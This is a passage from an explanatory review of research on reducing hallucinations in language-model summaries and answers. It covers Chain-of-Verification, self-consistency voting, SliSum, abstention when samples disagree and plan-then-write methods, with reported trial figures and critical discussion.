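The trial also measured the effect of a more detailed prompt without any request for reasoning. When the prompt was a single sentence asking for a summary, human summaries won on faithfulness 74% of the time. The rate fell to 68% with the default prompt, which added guidance on the type of document, quality criteria and a format, and in four of the five collections also forbade information that was not in the source. This drop was twice as large as the further drop from adding claim-listing. A different procedure, in which the model compared its draft with the source and then revised it, lowered the rate to 64%.

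A difference of three points could also be due to chance. If each of the 120 sources counted as one independent win or loss, the standard error of the win rate would be about four points. The real error is probably smaller, because each result averages over five models and three annotators and the same sources appear under every prompt. Liu and colleagues give no margin of error for this comparison. A win rate also doesn't count hallucinations, so a summary with one error instead of three may still lose to a human summary with none.

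### Checking a finished draft

Chain-of-Verification moves the reasoning to after the first draft. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft to agree with its answers.

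In one example, a user asks for politicians born in New York, and the model's draft answer includes Hillary Clinton. The model then generates a question about where she was born, answers Chicago, and leaves her out of the final list.

If the draft is still in the prompt when the model answers the questions in the third step, the model tends to repeat the draft's errors. The researchers therefore compared a "joint" version, which writes the questions and answers together with the draft in the prompt, with a "two-step" version, which answers the questions in a new prompt without the draft. A "factored" version goes further and gives each question its own prompt, so that one answer can't influence another.

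When Llama 65B was asked to list people by profession and birthplace, 17% of the names it gave were correct with a direct prompt, 29% with the joint version and 36% with the two-step version. The two-step version probably does better than the joint one because it hides the draft, not because it uses extra computation, since both write roughly the same questions and answers.

The check can work because a model often gets a fact right when asked about it separately, even if it gets the same fact wrong in a longer answer. Llama 65B answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly, although few of the names in its drafts were right. An open question such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" is a better check than a yes-or-no question such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?", because models' answers to yes-or-no questions tend to match what the question suggests. On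 a harder set of lists, precision was 22% with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions.

For biographies, the direct prompt had a FActScore of 55.9%. The joint version reached 60.8% and the factored version 63.7%. Adding a separate prompt to compare each question's answer with the draft raised the score to 71.4%. This last gain was the largest, but it required more computation, and the trial had no baseline that used the same amount of computation in another way.

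The biographies also became shorter, from 16.6 facts on average to 12.3. Multiplying these counts by the scores gives about 9.3 supported and 7.3 unsupported facts before checking, and 8.8 supported and 3.5 unsupported facts after. The method therefore removed about half of the unsupported facts and few of the supported ones. It was less selective on the lists, where the two-step version cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per answer but also cut correct names by more than a third, from 0.59 to 0.38.

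The same study added "Let's think step by step" to a direct prompt for Llama 2 70B Chat. The FActScore for biographies hardly changed, from 41.3% to 41.1%, but wrong names in the lists of people rose from 3.9 to 8.9 per answer. Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that standard chain of thought seems poorly suited to this kind of hallucination.

All of these tasks were closed-book, so the model could check its draft only against its own memory. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that Chain-of-Verification may confirm wrong answers when it has no external data. The errors that Tan and colleagues found in every one of a model's samples are the most likely to pass such a check. A source text would be more reliable to check against. If the model had to answer "When does the director expect the wing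 to reopen?" from the museum article, without seeing a draft that gave the date as December, it would probably answer September, but the trial did not test this.

Having a model check its answers can also make them less accurate. On three sets of reasoning questions, Nguyen and colleagues found that Chain-of-Verification averaged 77.8% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for ordinary chain of thought.

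*HalluClean* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) uses a different check, in which the model sees the whole text at once. Given a document and its summary, the model plans how to look for hallucinations, carries out the plan step by step and gives a yes-or-no verdict. If the verdict is yes, it uses its analysis to revise the summary. On summaries from a benchmark of hallucinated texts, GPT-3.5 Turbo eliminated 59.5% of hallucinations with this procedure and 14.5% when simply asked to detect and revise them, according to a GPT-4o-mini judge.

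Most of the improvement in detecting hallucinations in summaries came from a short description of the task, which was to read a document and a summary and decide whether the summary contained hallucinated content. Zhao and Zhang measured detection by F1, a score that is high only if the model finds most of the faulty summaries and raises few false alarms. The description alone raised F1 from 24.7% to 60.0%, and the planning and reasoning steps raised it to 65.9%. Reasoning helped far more in question answering, where the description raised F1 from 33.5% to 39.3% and the reasoning raised it to 67.8%.

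The description also led the model to flag more sound summaries as faulty. If half of the test summaries were faulty, which fits the reported scores, the model's F1 and accuracy imply that the description raised the share of faulty summaries flagged from about 15% to 52% and the share of sound summaries flagged from 3% to 21%. Adding the reasoning steps then raised detection of faulty summaries to about 60% without increasing false alarms. False alarms matter here because the model then revises summaries that had nothing wrong with them.

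A stronger model gained less. DeepSeek-V3 already had an F1 of 55.0% on summaries when asked directly, and HalluClean raised it to 62.9%.

### Fewer errors, but harder to detect

Users of language models often check the output with a detector, a program that estimates how likely a text is to contain a hallucination. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested how chain-of-thought prompts affect eight such detectors. They used four open models and three kinds of chain-of-thought prompt, and the tasks were answering questions from three main datasets and summarizing news articles.

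Chain of thought made the models' answers more accurate on most of the question sets. For Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, a set of questions about less well-known subjects, accuracy by text matching rose from 30.3% to 35.1%. The basic chain-of-thought prompt barely changed how closely the model's summaries matched the references in meaning (91.8% to 91.1%), so the evidence that chain of thought reduces hallucination comes mainly from questions with short answers.

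The study measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucination higher than a randomly chosen correct output. Chain of thought lowered AUROC in 440 (57%) of 768 combinations of model, prompt, dataset, detector and way of judging correctness. That is not far above the half expected if chain of thought made no difference. The effect depended strongly on the type of detector.

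Some detectors use the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, on the assumption that it is less certain when it makes something up. Reasoning undermines this assumption because once the model has written an argument for an answer, that answer follows naturally from the text and gets a high probability even if it is wrong. AUROC fell in 64 of 96 combinations for perplexity, the simplest detector of this type, and in 68 of 96 for a more elaborate one called In-Context Sharpness.

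Other detectors ask a model to assess the output, and a wrong answer is more convincing when it comes with an argument. When asked for Walter Matthau's first film, a model gave a wrong answer and added that it was relying on sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia. Its stated certainty rose from 0.2 with the direct prompt to 1.0. Cheng and colleagues found that performance fell most for this type of detector. SelfCheckGPT-Prompt, which they place in this group, did worse in 68 of 96 combinations, the same number as In-Context Sharpness.

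Detectors that compare several samples held up better, because an argument can make one answer look certain without making every other sample agree with it. For the Matthau question, 3 of 15 further samples named the right film, *The Kentuckian*, and this disagreement was still a warning sign. EigenScore, which measures how much the samples differ in the model's internal representations, did worse in 48 of 96 combinations. On the news summaries, EigenScore and an entailment-based version of SelfCheckGPT did worse in 23 of 48 combinations, compared with 39 of 48 for perplexity and In-Context Sharpness.

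Chain of thought may cause some of the decline by correcting the obvious errors. The remaining errors would then be harder to detect on average, even if no individual error had become harder to detect. This can't be the full explanation, because the probabilities also shifted on questions that the models still got wrong with chain of thought.

The share of outputs with an undetected hallucination depends on both how often the model hallucinates and how often a detector catches it. Suppose that a direct prompt produces hallucinations in 20% of outputs and the detector catches 70% of them, leaving 6% of outputs with an undetected hallucination. If chain of thought lowers the hallucination rate to 16% but the detector then catches only 60%, the undetected share rises slightly, to 6.4%.

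Highlights in a model's reasoning can also mislead human readers. Nguyen and colleagues gave 63 students up to two minutes per question to decide whether a model's answer was correct. Half of the answers showed the tagged facts as coloured highlights, and the others had the same reasoning without highlights. With highlights, the students took 47 seconds on average instead of 62 and recognized 84% of the correct answers instead of 79%. But they recognized only 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% without highlights.

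## Trials of voting across several drafts

In the original trial of self-consistency, Wang and colleagues had a simple program read the final answer from each of the model's 40 chains of thought, for example by taking the first number after the words "The answer is". The method returns the answer a that maximizes

Σ_i 1(a_i = a)

Here a_i is the final answer of chain i, and 1(a_i = a) equals 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise. The sum is the number of votes for a.

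The gains varied with the model and the task. On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, voting raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy from 60.1% to 78.0%, but it raised the accuracy of UL2, a much smaller model, only from 4.1% to 7.3%. PaLM-540B gained 18 points on GSM8K and less than two on a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to its chain made almost no difference, because right and wrong chains had similar probabilities.

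Counting exact matches doesn't work for free text. One draft about the Lisbon museum might read "The east wing closed on 3 March because of water damage" and another "Water damage has shut the museum's east wing". Both are correct, but each gets only one vote, and five differently worded drafts end in a five-way tie. Drafts can also agree on the date and disagree on the cause, so a vote between whole drafts would waste much of their information. Some later methods look for agreement by counting sentences or words, while others leave the decision to a model.

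### Methods in which a model decides

Universal Self-Consistency puts all the drafts into one prompt and asks the model to pick the most consistent one. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) tested it mostly with eight drafts in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*. Despite its name, the method is a form of judge selection, in which the model judges the drafts by how well they agree with each other.

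Where a program can count the answers, having the model choose among them was almost as accurate as majority voting. Google's PaLM 2-L solved 90.2% of GSM8K problems when the model chose, 90.4% with majority voting and 85.7% with a single answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 62.1% to 67.7% for PaLM 2-L and from 79.8% to 82.5% for GPT-3.5. Summaries of government reports improved from 38.8 to 40.2 on ROUGE-1, and summaries of television transcripts from 30.6 to 31.7.

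The ROUGE scores are weak evidence about hallucination because much of the improvement may reflect how much a summary covers. When Chen and colleagues asked for the most detailed draft instead of the most consistent one, ROUGE-1 rose further, to 42.4 and 33.0. Adding more drafts did not reliably help. The transcript summaries stopped improving after five drafts, and accuracy on GSM8K fell when the number of drafts rose from eight to 16.

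Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross*, tested fine-grained self-consistency, which prompts the model to extract what five drafts have in common and combine it into a new text instead of choosing one draft. When GPT-3.5 summarized news articles, a randomly chosen draft scored 37.3 on ROUGE-1, the draft chosen by Universal Self-Consistency 37.7 and the merged text 38.6. GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave the merged summary the top score for 54% of the articles, compared with 26.5% for Universal Self-Consistency and 19.5% for a program that picks the draft with the most word overlap. None of these results separately measures whether the source supports the summary.

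One of the paper's examples, an article about the tennis player Andy Murray's wedding, shows how much this merging can differ from a majority vote. The merged summary calls Murray a two-time Grand Slam champion, although only one of the five drafts does. It also leaves out that the wedding is on Saturday, which three of the drafts mention. A majority vote on claims would have dropped the Grand Slam description and kept the day.

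### Counting sentences and words

In *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024) sampled 50 answers to each question and split them into sentences, which they treated as atomic claims to save computation. They used a clustering program to group sentences with similar meanings and dropped every group with fewer than a minimum number of sentences. They then took the longest sentence from each remaining group and had the model combine those sentences into one answer.

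On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need several facts each, ChatGPT's ordinary answers contained 37.1% of the short reference answers, the single draft that agreed most with the others contained 39.1%, and the combined answers contained 44.1%. Choosing the groups by checking them against Wikipedia instead of by their size gave 45.0%, so agreement did nearly as well as an outside source on recall, the share of the wanted facts that an answer includes. But the combined answers were almost twice as long as the ordinary ones, and the trial did not report what share of their claims were false.

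*Sample & Select* is a voting method for summaries, and it needs no judge. The model writes five versions of the next sentence, a program keeps the one with the highest score, and the model continues from there. In *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, Malon and Zhu (2024) give each word in a version one point for every version that contains it, then average the points over the words. Suppose four versions read "The director expects the wing to reopen in September" and the fifth has "December" instead. The eight shared words get five points each, "September" gets four and "December" gets one. The September sentence scores 44/9, or 4.89, and the December sentence 41/9, or 4.56.

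With Llama 2 13B, the method raised the SummaC score from 0.447 to 0.619 on CNN and Daily Mail articles and from 0.356 to 0.522 on XSum, compared with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next word. When the program chose sentences from five complete drafts without letting the model continue from each choice, the CNN and Daily Mail score reached only 0.510.

The results were different on QAFactEval, a question-answering metric. Beam search is the fairer comparison because it also explores several continuations, though it keeps the most probable ones instead of the most widely shared. With Llama 2, voting scored slightly higher than beam search on one dataset (0.642 to 0.637) and lower on the other (0.600 to 0.616). With Mistral 7B, beam search scored higher on both datasets, and voting also scored below greedy decoding on XSum (0.559 to 0.575).

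Human raters judged Llama 2's summaries of 50 articles to be better with voting than with beam search on only one of the datasets. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, they marked 4.6% of sentences as unsupported with voting and 8.5% with beam search. On XSum, voting lowered the share of unsupported sentences from 7.7% to 6.1% but raised the share of contradictions from 0.8% to 2.5%, so the two kinds of error together were about as common as with beam search.

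Integrative Decoding moves the vote to each token. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrative Decoding*, first sample several responses r_1 to r_k to a prompt x. For each response, they build a new input that contains the prompt, the response and the prompt again. The model processes all these inputs side by side, and the next token y_t is the one that maximizes

Σ_j log p(y_t | y_1 … y_(t−1), x, r_j, x)

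Every input then continues with the same token. Adding log probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so a token that is very unlikely after one response can lose even if it is likely after the others. The method works only with models whose token probabilities are available.

The trial tested six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on closed-book tasks. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose by 3.7 to 10 points. In short biographies of computer scientists, the share of correct statements rose by 1.1 to 15.4 points. Llama 3 gained the most, but 58% of its statements were still wrong. In long answers, often of more than a thousand tokens, the share of true claims rose by only 0.6 to 2.2 points, and the main benefit was a larger number of true claims.

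### Voting over overlapping parts of the source

The methods so far sample repeatedly from the same input. Li, Li and Zhang (2024), in *Improving Faithfulness of Large Language Models in Summarization*, instead vary what the model reads. Their method, SliSum, slides a window over the document and has the model summarize each window separately. For news, the window is about 150 words and moves 50 words at a time, so the model summarizes each passage three times, each time with different text around it. For scientific papers, the window is about 750 words and moves 150 words at a time, which gives five summaries of each passage. SliSum also adds summaries of the beginning and end of the document, where fewer windows overlap.

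A program then splits all the local summaries into sentences and groups those with similar wording. The distance between two sentences is 1 minus their ROUGE-1 score, and sentences count as neighbours if it is at most 0.25. As a first vote on whether an event belongs in the summary, the program discards groups with fewer than two sentences for news or three for papers.

A second vote determines how the summary describes the event. The model sorts the sentences in each group by the fact they state, and the largest set wins. In an example about the Chinese province of Shandong, the model wrote from two windows that the province's location had made it an economic centre, and from a third that it was the economic centre of ancient China. The first claim won by two to one. In a tie, the sentence from the latest window wins, because the passage is nearer the start of that window and models tend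 to summarize the start of a text more accurately. Finally, the model joins the winning sentences with connecting words, under instructions not to change their meaning.

The second vote can only resolve contradictions between sentences that the first step grouped together. In an example from Li and colleagues, Einstein won the Nobel Prize for philosophy of science in one local summary and for the law of the photoelectric effect in another. By their formula, the distance between the two sentences is about 0.46. At that distance, the program would group them only if other sentences linked them, so the model might never compare them.

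The trial covered 100 documents from each of four collections. These are the average SummaC scores, out of 100, for an ordinary summary and then for SliSum:

| Source | Llama 2 13B | Claude 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 46.9 → 51.7 | 50.3 → 58.2 | 49.3 → 58.3 |
| XSum articles | 25.3 → 25.8 | 23.6 → 26.8 | 23.8 → 27.4 |
| Papers from several sciences | 42.7 → 64.1 | 61.6 → 75.3 | 62.3 → 68.5 |
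| Biomedical papers | 52.7 → 69.6 | 67.4 → 79.8 | 65.5 → 79.6 |

Most of the larger gains were on the papers, which are much longer than the news articles. To separate the effect of length from that of style, Li and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 on news articles of 500 to 3,000 words, with 25 articles at each length. SliSum's advantage grew with length. Between 1,000 and 3,000 words, its scores on the CNN and Daily Mail articles stayed level while those of ordinary summaries fell.

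GPT-3.5's ordinary summaries of biomedical papers scored 67.3 on FactCC, a classifier that looks for conflicts between a summary and its source. Voting over repeated summaries of the whole paper raised the score to 70.4. Dividing the paper into separate windows gave 74.4, and letting the windows overlap gave 81.7. Voting on the same input therefore accounted for only about a fifth of the total gain. Voting was still necessary, because without it the overlapping windows left contradictory statements in the summary and did worse than separate ones.

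All three models date from 2023. Short windows help with long inputs, which later models may handle better, so the gains could be much smaller today. The trial also relied entirely on automatic scores. Sentences that summarize a short window may stay close to its wording, which raises their scores on entailment metrics.

### Withholding answers when samples disagree

A model can also decline to answer when its drafts disagree. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on TriviaQA, a closed-book set of trivia questions, by having the model answer each question several times. For Gemma 2 9B, wrong answers fell from 22.0% of questions to 11.3%, while correct answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.0%.

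Other models lost many more correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B cut its wrong answers from 14.8% to 2.1%, but its correct answers fell from 79.9% to 58.4%, so it lost 1.7 correct answers for each wrong one it avoided. Qwen2.5 3B cut its wrong answers from 40.5% to 1.7%, but its correct answers fell from 55.5% to 14.8%. Altinisik and colleagues observed that the smaller Qwen and Llama models often failed to check reliably whether their answers agreed, and suggested that a stronger model might need to do the checking. Some of the lost correct answers may therefore be due to errors in the comparison step rather than real disagreement.

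Agreement among samples was also a less reliable sign of a correct answer on harder questions. On HotpotQA, where each question requires several facts, Gemma 2 9B got 44.2% of answers right when it had to answer every question. When it could abstain if its samples disagreed, 55.9% of the answers it still gave were correct.

When there is a source, an abstention rule can include it. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) combines three scores between 0 and 1: the agreement A among three answers, the stability P of the answer when the question is reworded, and the share C of the answer's content words that the source contains. The model abstains if

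1 − (A + P + C)/3 > 0.55

Suppose someone asks what caused the water damage at the Lisbon museum and all three answers are "a burst pipe". If the reworded question gets the same answer, A and P are both 1. Even if the source gives the answer no support and C is 0, this agreement keeps the left side down to 0.33, so the rule lets the answer through.

The check also takes a lot of computation for a short answer. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) uses the number of matching answers out of seven as an abstention score, and lists eight model calls and 5,420 tokens for the procedure. Users could not set the randomness of answers from GPT-5.1, one of the models in the study, so the researchers had to rely on the variation from its default sampling.

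### Errors that the samples share

An early test of formal reasoning suggested that drafts can share the same errors. In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) gave InstructGPT a list of rules, such as "Each yumpus is angry", and asked whether a statement followed. The rules described invented creatures, so the model had to rely on the prompt. On problems that needed five steps, 54.5% of its proofs were valid. With 40 samples per problem, the figure was 56%.

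One version of self-consistency grouped samples that contained the same proof and added up their probabilities, adjusted for length, instead of giving each sample one vote. When the model got a problem wrong, it was often because the wrong proof had a higher total probability than the right one. In one example, the rules implied that a creature called Polly was angry. One sample went past the rule it needed and ended with "Rompuses are not angry", which was not in the prompt. The model gave this sample an average probability of about 0.98 per token, compared with 0.95 for the correct proof.

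The test with 40 samples had only 100 problems, so its standard error is about five points and it can't rule out a modest benefit. But it would probably have detected a gain as large as the 18 points PaLM-540B achieved on GSM8K. The task also had a source, so the failure resembles an unfaithful summary more than a wrong trivia answer does.

Later work reaches similar conclusions. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) cites a finding by Bahuguna that voting made small models less accurate on most hard science problems. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) rates agreement among one model's outputs as less independent evidence than a reliable outside record. When a model writes a summary, the source document is such a record, but most of these voting methods compare the drafts only with one another.

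### True details that disappear, and the cost

SliSum keeps an event only if a minimum number of local summaries mention it. In a test of GPT-3.5 on 25 biomedical papers, with five summaries of each passage, raising the minimum from three mentions to five increased the FactCC score from 81.6 to 83.9 but lowered ROUGE-1 from 51.4 to 32.7. The stricter vote produced summaries that were slightly better supported but left out much of the important content.

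Having a model merge the drafts can have the same effect. In their trial of Integrative Decoding, Cheng and colleagues also tested fine-grained self-consistency on long closed-book answers. For GLM4, a Chinese open model, the share of true claims rose from 87.2% to 90.3%, but the average number of true claims fell from about 80 to 49. These figures imply that the average answer lost roughly seven false claims and 31 true ones. The method reduced the number of true claims for all six models.

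In the same trial, Universal Self-Consistency kept more of the content, but the share of true claims in long answers fell slightly for all six models. On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers from Llama 2 dropped from 50.7% to 46.3%. Cheng and colleagues found that the models tended to choose the first draft in the prompt, and Thirukovalluru and colleagues saw the same in their own trial. But Chen and colleagues had shuffled the drafts and found hardly any change. PaLM 2-L's choices scored 40.0 on government reports, compared with 38.5 for a random draft, so this model was not choosing by position alone. The selection step may work only for models that can compare several long texts at once.

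The methods differ greatly in how much time they add. Cheng and colleagues measured the time per token of the final answer when Llama 3 used four samples. Universal Self-Consistency took nine times as long as generating a single answer, Integrative Decoding took 11 times as long, and fine-grained self-consistency took 19 times as long. Two methods that checked each claim against the other drafts took 71 and 82 times as long. SliSum added far less time because each window is short. With Llama 2, it took 1.5 to 2.1 times as long as ordinary summarization.

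### Different results for different models

The original gains came from models that often failed at school mathematics. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, repeated the method with four much stronger models on 100 GSM8K problems. The accuracy of the majority answer was:

| Model | 1 sample | 5 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 90% | 86% |
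| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 86% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98% | 99% | 98% |

Voting corrected some answers but made others wrong. With 20 samples, GPT-5.2 solved 18 of the 22 problems it had got wrong with one sample, but failed on 10 of the 78 it had got right. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14 problems it had got wrong and failed on 18 it had got right. In one problem, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, so the answer is $10. The single sample was correct, but the five samples gave 10, 12, 12, 12 and 10, so the majority answer was wrong.

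The differences between the models may be partly due to chance. Only GPT-5.2's gain with five samples was statistically significant (p = 0.031). If voting had no effect, eight independent comparisons would still produce at least one result this strong about 22% of the time.

The single-sample scores are also surprisingly low. In the trial of fine-grained self-consistency, GPT-4, which is several generations older than GPT-5.2, solved 87.5% of GSM8K problems with a single answer. Mehta limited each response to 1,024 tokens, and the answer-extraction program took the last number in a response if it found no clearly marked answer. Cut-off responses or wrongly extracted numbers may therefore explain some of the apparent errors and some of the answers that voting seemed to fix or spoil.

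## Trials of planning before writing

Plan-then-write decides the content before the model starts writing, whereas voting works on existing drafts. A model can learn to plan from thousands of training examples, each containing a document, a plan and a summary, or a user can ask for a plan in the prompt. Most of the positive evidence comes from models trained to plan, and it may not apply to prompting because the training also changes how the model writes.

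Summarization datasets contain no plans, so researchers use a program or a separate language model to derive a plan that could have led to each reference summary. If the summary contains facts that its source doesn't support, the plan usually contains them too, and a model trained on these plans learns to include unsupported facts in its own.

### Lists of names, dates and numbers

Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, used a simple plan called an entity chain, which lists the names, dates and numbers of a summary in order of appearance. For the Lisbon museum, a chain might read "Lisbon | 3 March | €4 million | September". They trained PEGASUS to write the chain and then the summary in one pass, with the article still available while it wrote the summary.

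Writing the chain did little by itself to improve faithfulness. Annotators rated summaries of 50 XSum articles from 1 (fully unfaithful) to 5 (fully faithful). Each article's reference summary contained at least one name, date or number missing from the article. PEGASUS averaged 3.15 without chains and 3.11 with them. A version that had also been trained to plan during pretraining, the general training before training on XSum, averaged 3.31.

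A program can correct the chain by deleting every entity that the article doesn't contain. The model then writes a new summary from what is left. In one example, the model planned a report of a football transfer with the chain "Walsall | Falkirk | Liam Leahy | two". The program deleted "Liam" and "two", which were not in the article, and the model wrote that Walsall had signed the Falkirk defender Leahy "on a free transfer".

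The program could not check that last detail because it contains no name, date or number. In the museum summary, the same procedure would delete "December" and "Portugal" but leave in the burst pipe. Entities that pass the check can also appear in false sentences. When the researchers supplied the chain "Brent Crude | Unions" for an article about Lord Browne, a former head of BP, the model called him the former chief executive "of the Unions".

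Narayan and colleagues also tried cleaning the training data. They kept only the examples in which every entity in the reference summary appears in the article, which left 62,700 of 204,000. These are the average faithfulness ratings for the same 50 articles, using the version with planning in its pretraining:

| Training data | No chain | Chain | Chain with unsupported entities deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
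| All examples | 3.15 | 3.31 | 3.53 |
| Cleaned examples | 3.37 | 3.55 | 3.85 |

Only the combination of cleaned data and deletion was significantly better than ordinary PEGASUS. Cleaning the data without planning achieved almost a third of that gain. Annotators also rated summaries of 50 articles whose reference summaries contained only entities from the article. Ordinary PEGASUS scored 4.20 on these, and Narayan and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the systems.

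### Questions and answers as a plan

Narayan, Maynez and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint*, used question-answer pairs as the plan, which they call a blueprint. Unlike an entity chain, a pair such as "When does the director expect the wing to reopen? September" ties the month to an event, which makes it harder to attach the month to the wrong event.

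To create blueprints for training, a program generated many question-answer pairs from each reference summary. It discarded a pair if answering the question from the summary gave a different answer, and kept at most one pair for each claim. The researchers then trained LongT5, a 3-billion-parameter model built for long inputs. One version writes the whole blueprint and then the summary, while another plans and writes one sentence at a time.

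An entailment model estimated what percentage of the summary sentences the source implied:

| Source | No plan | Whole blueprint first | One sentence at a time | One sentence at a time, unanswerable questions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages that answer a search query | 82.5 | 83.6 | 84.8 | 85.5 |
| Web pages about a film, company or animal | 56.1 | 60.6 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
| Television transcripts | 8.4 | 8.5 | 20.8 | 24.1 |

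Planning one sentence at a time improved the score on all three datasets, and most on the transcripts, though the score there was still very low. LongT5 processed only the first 4,096 tokens of its input, about half of an average transcript, so it had to generate the rest of the plot without the source text. The metric may also have missed some correct sentences, because characters often reveal the plot indirectly and over several scenes.

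The last column shows the results when a program removes any question that the source cannot answer, much as unsupported entities were deleted earlier. Restricting the model to one question per sentence worked about as well, with scores of 85.7, 65.4 and 24.8, though nothing checked those questions against the source. Part of the benefit may therefore come from writing simpler sentences, which contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

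People picked the best of several summaries for content and fluency, with the reference as a guide. They did not rate the summaries' faithfulness. For the search queries, they picked LongT5 without a plan 49% of the time and the sentence-by-sentence version 30% of the time. For the transcripts, the two were about equal, at 42% and 44%.

Raters also checked whether the summaries followed their blueprints. On the transcripts, 12% of the question-answer pairs were missing from summaries planned one sentence at a time, compared with 27% when the model wrote the whole blueprint first. A model that follows its plan closely also repeats the plan's mistakes. For an article about the writer Abraham Verghese, the model generated a question about the year his novel *Cutting for Stone* won the Man Booker Prize, answered 2007 and wrote a sentence to match. The novel came out in 2009 and never won the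 prize, so no answer to the question could have been correct.

Narayan and colleagues also trained a version in two stages, one for the blueprint and one for the summary. It scored 61.4 on the search queries, far below the 82.5 of LongT5 without a plan. They blame the poor blueprints from the first stage. Asking a model for a plan in one prompt and a summary in the next has a similar structure, though the blueprint models were much smaller and older than the models people now prompt.

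### Questions that call for an explanation

Separate stages can work with a different kind of plan. *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied summaries of scientific papers for general readers. Almost a fifth of the sentences in such summaries explain something, such as one that compares the cerebellum to a coach who watches a move and gives tips for the next one.

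The plan is a list of unanswered questions, each meant to prompt an explanation. A program that analyses how the parts of a text relate found the explanations in the reference summaries, along with the statements they explain. GPT-4o then turned each statement into a question, such as how the cerebellum uses feedback to adjust the timing of movements. In the better of two versions, one copy of Mistral 7B learned to write the questions from the paper, and another learned to write the summary from the paper and the questions.

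The comparison that isolates planning is with Mistral 7B trained on the same summaries without plans. The trial measured agreement with the paper by SummaC, and agreement with outside knowledge by VeriScore, which extracts claims from a summary and looks them up:

| Dataset | SummaC, no plan → plan | SummaC, human summaries | VeriScore, no plan → plan | VeriScore, human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
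| SciNews | 64.1 → 72.4 | 45.1 | 0.56 → 0.71 | 0.81 |
| eLife | 58.3 → 61.4 | 49.4 | 0.58 → 0.75 | 0.83 |
| PLOS | 60.0 → 62.3 | 53.4 | 0.57 → 0.72 | 0.87 |

The entailment metric and VeriScore rank the human summaries very differently. The entailment metric measures faithfulness to the paper. It counts a comparison with a coach as unsupported because the paper doesn't mention a coach, even though the comparison is useful to a reader. VeriScore measures factuality and accepts true background information. Planning improved both scores, but faithfulness rose by only two or three points on two of the three datasets.

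Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B with question-and-answer blueprints. Its SummaC scores were within about one point of those for the new plans on every dataset, so the choice between the two hardly affected faithfulness. The new plans scored 0.09 to 0.13 higher on VeriScore. When the questions came from passages that explained nothing, VeriScore fell to between 0.49 and 0.54, below the score of the model without a plan.

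People rated summaries of 15 papers, with three raters for each summary. On every criterion, including faithfulness, they preferred the planned summaries to those from the model trained without plans. They rated the human summaries highest. These ratings are better evidence than the automatic scores alone, but the sample is small.

### Stories and television transcripts

In *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts* (2025), Grenander, Varia and colleagues tested planning with Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on short stories and television transcripts of about 7,600 tokens each. They checked the claims in some of the story summaries by hand.

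Errors in text about a story often involve who did what and when. In one science fiction story, Captain Linden and his lieutenant sound their ship's siren to frighten off attackers, and Linden gives the local leader a musical medallion. Phi-3.5-mini, trained without plans, wrote that the two men sounded the siren again, which they never do, and placed the gift too late in the story. Every name it used appears in the story, so deleting unsupported names would not have fixed these errors.

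The researchers therefore designed a plan that lists events in short sentences, such as "Gravgak knocks Linden unconscious." For training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet derived these plans from the reference summaries. They also tested question-and-answer blueprints and a combination of the two. For each kind of plan, one model learned to write the plan and then the summary in a single pass. Another learned to write plans and summaries as separate tasks, and at test time it wrote only the summary.

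Two of the authors read five stories, broke the summaries into atomic claims and checked each claim against the story. The table gives the share of supported claims, together with three automatic scores for the story dataset:

| Plan | Human-rated faithfulness | AlignScore | QAFactEval (1 to 5) | FineSurE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 53.2 | 1.83 | 66.3 |
| Questions and answers, written first | 68.0% | 57.3 | 1.75 | 63.4 |
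| Questions and answers, separate task | 78.4% | 53.9 | 1.76 | 67.4 |
| Events, written first | 74.1% | 52.4 | 1.63 | 61.3 |
| Events, separate task | 74.2% | 52.3 | 1.78 | 66.1 |
| Events and questions, written first | 71.3% | 51.9 | 1.96 | 57.8 |
| Events and questions, separate task | 77.4% | 54.4 | 2.21 | 67.1 |
| Events, plan supplied by Claude | 84.6% | 50.0 | 1.97 | 71.9 |

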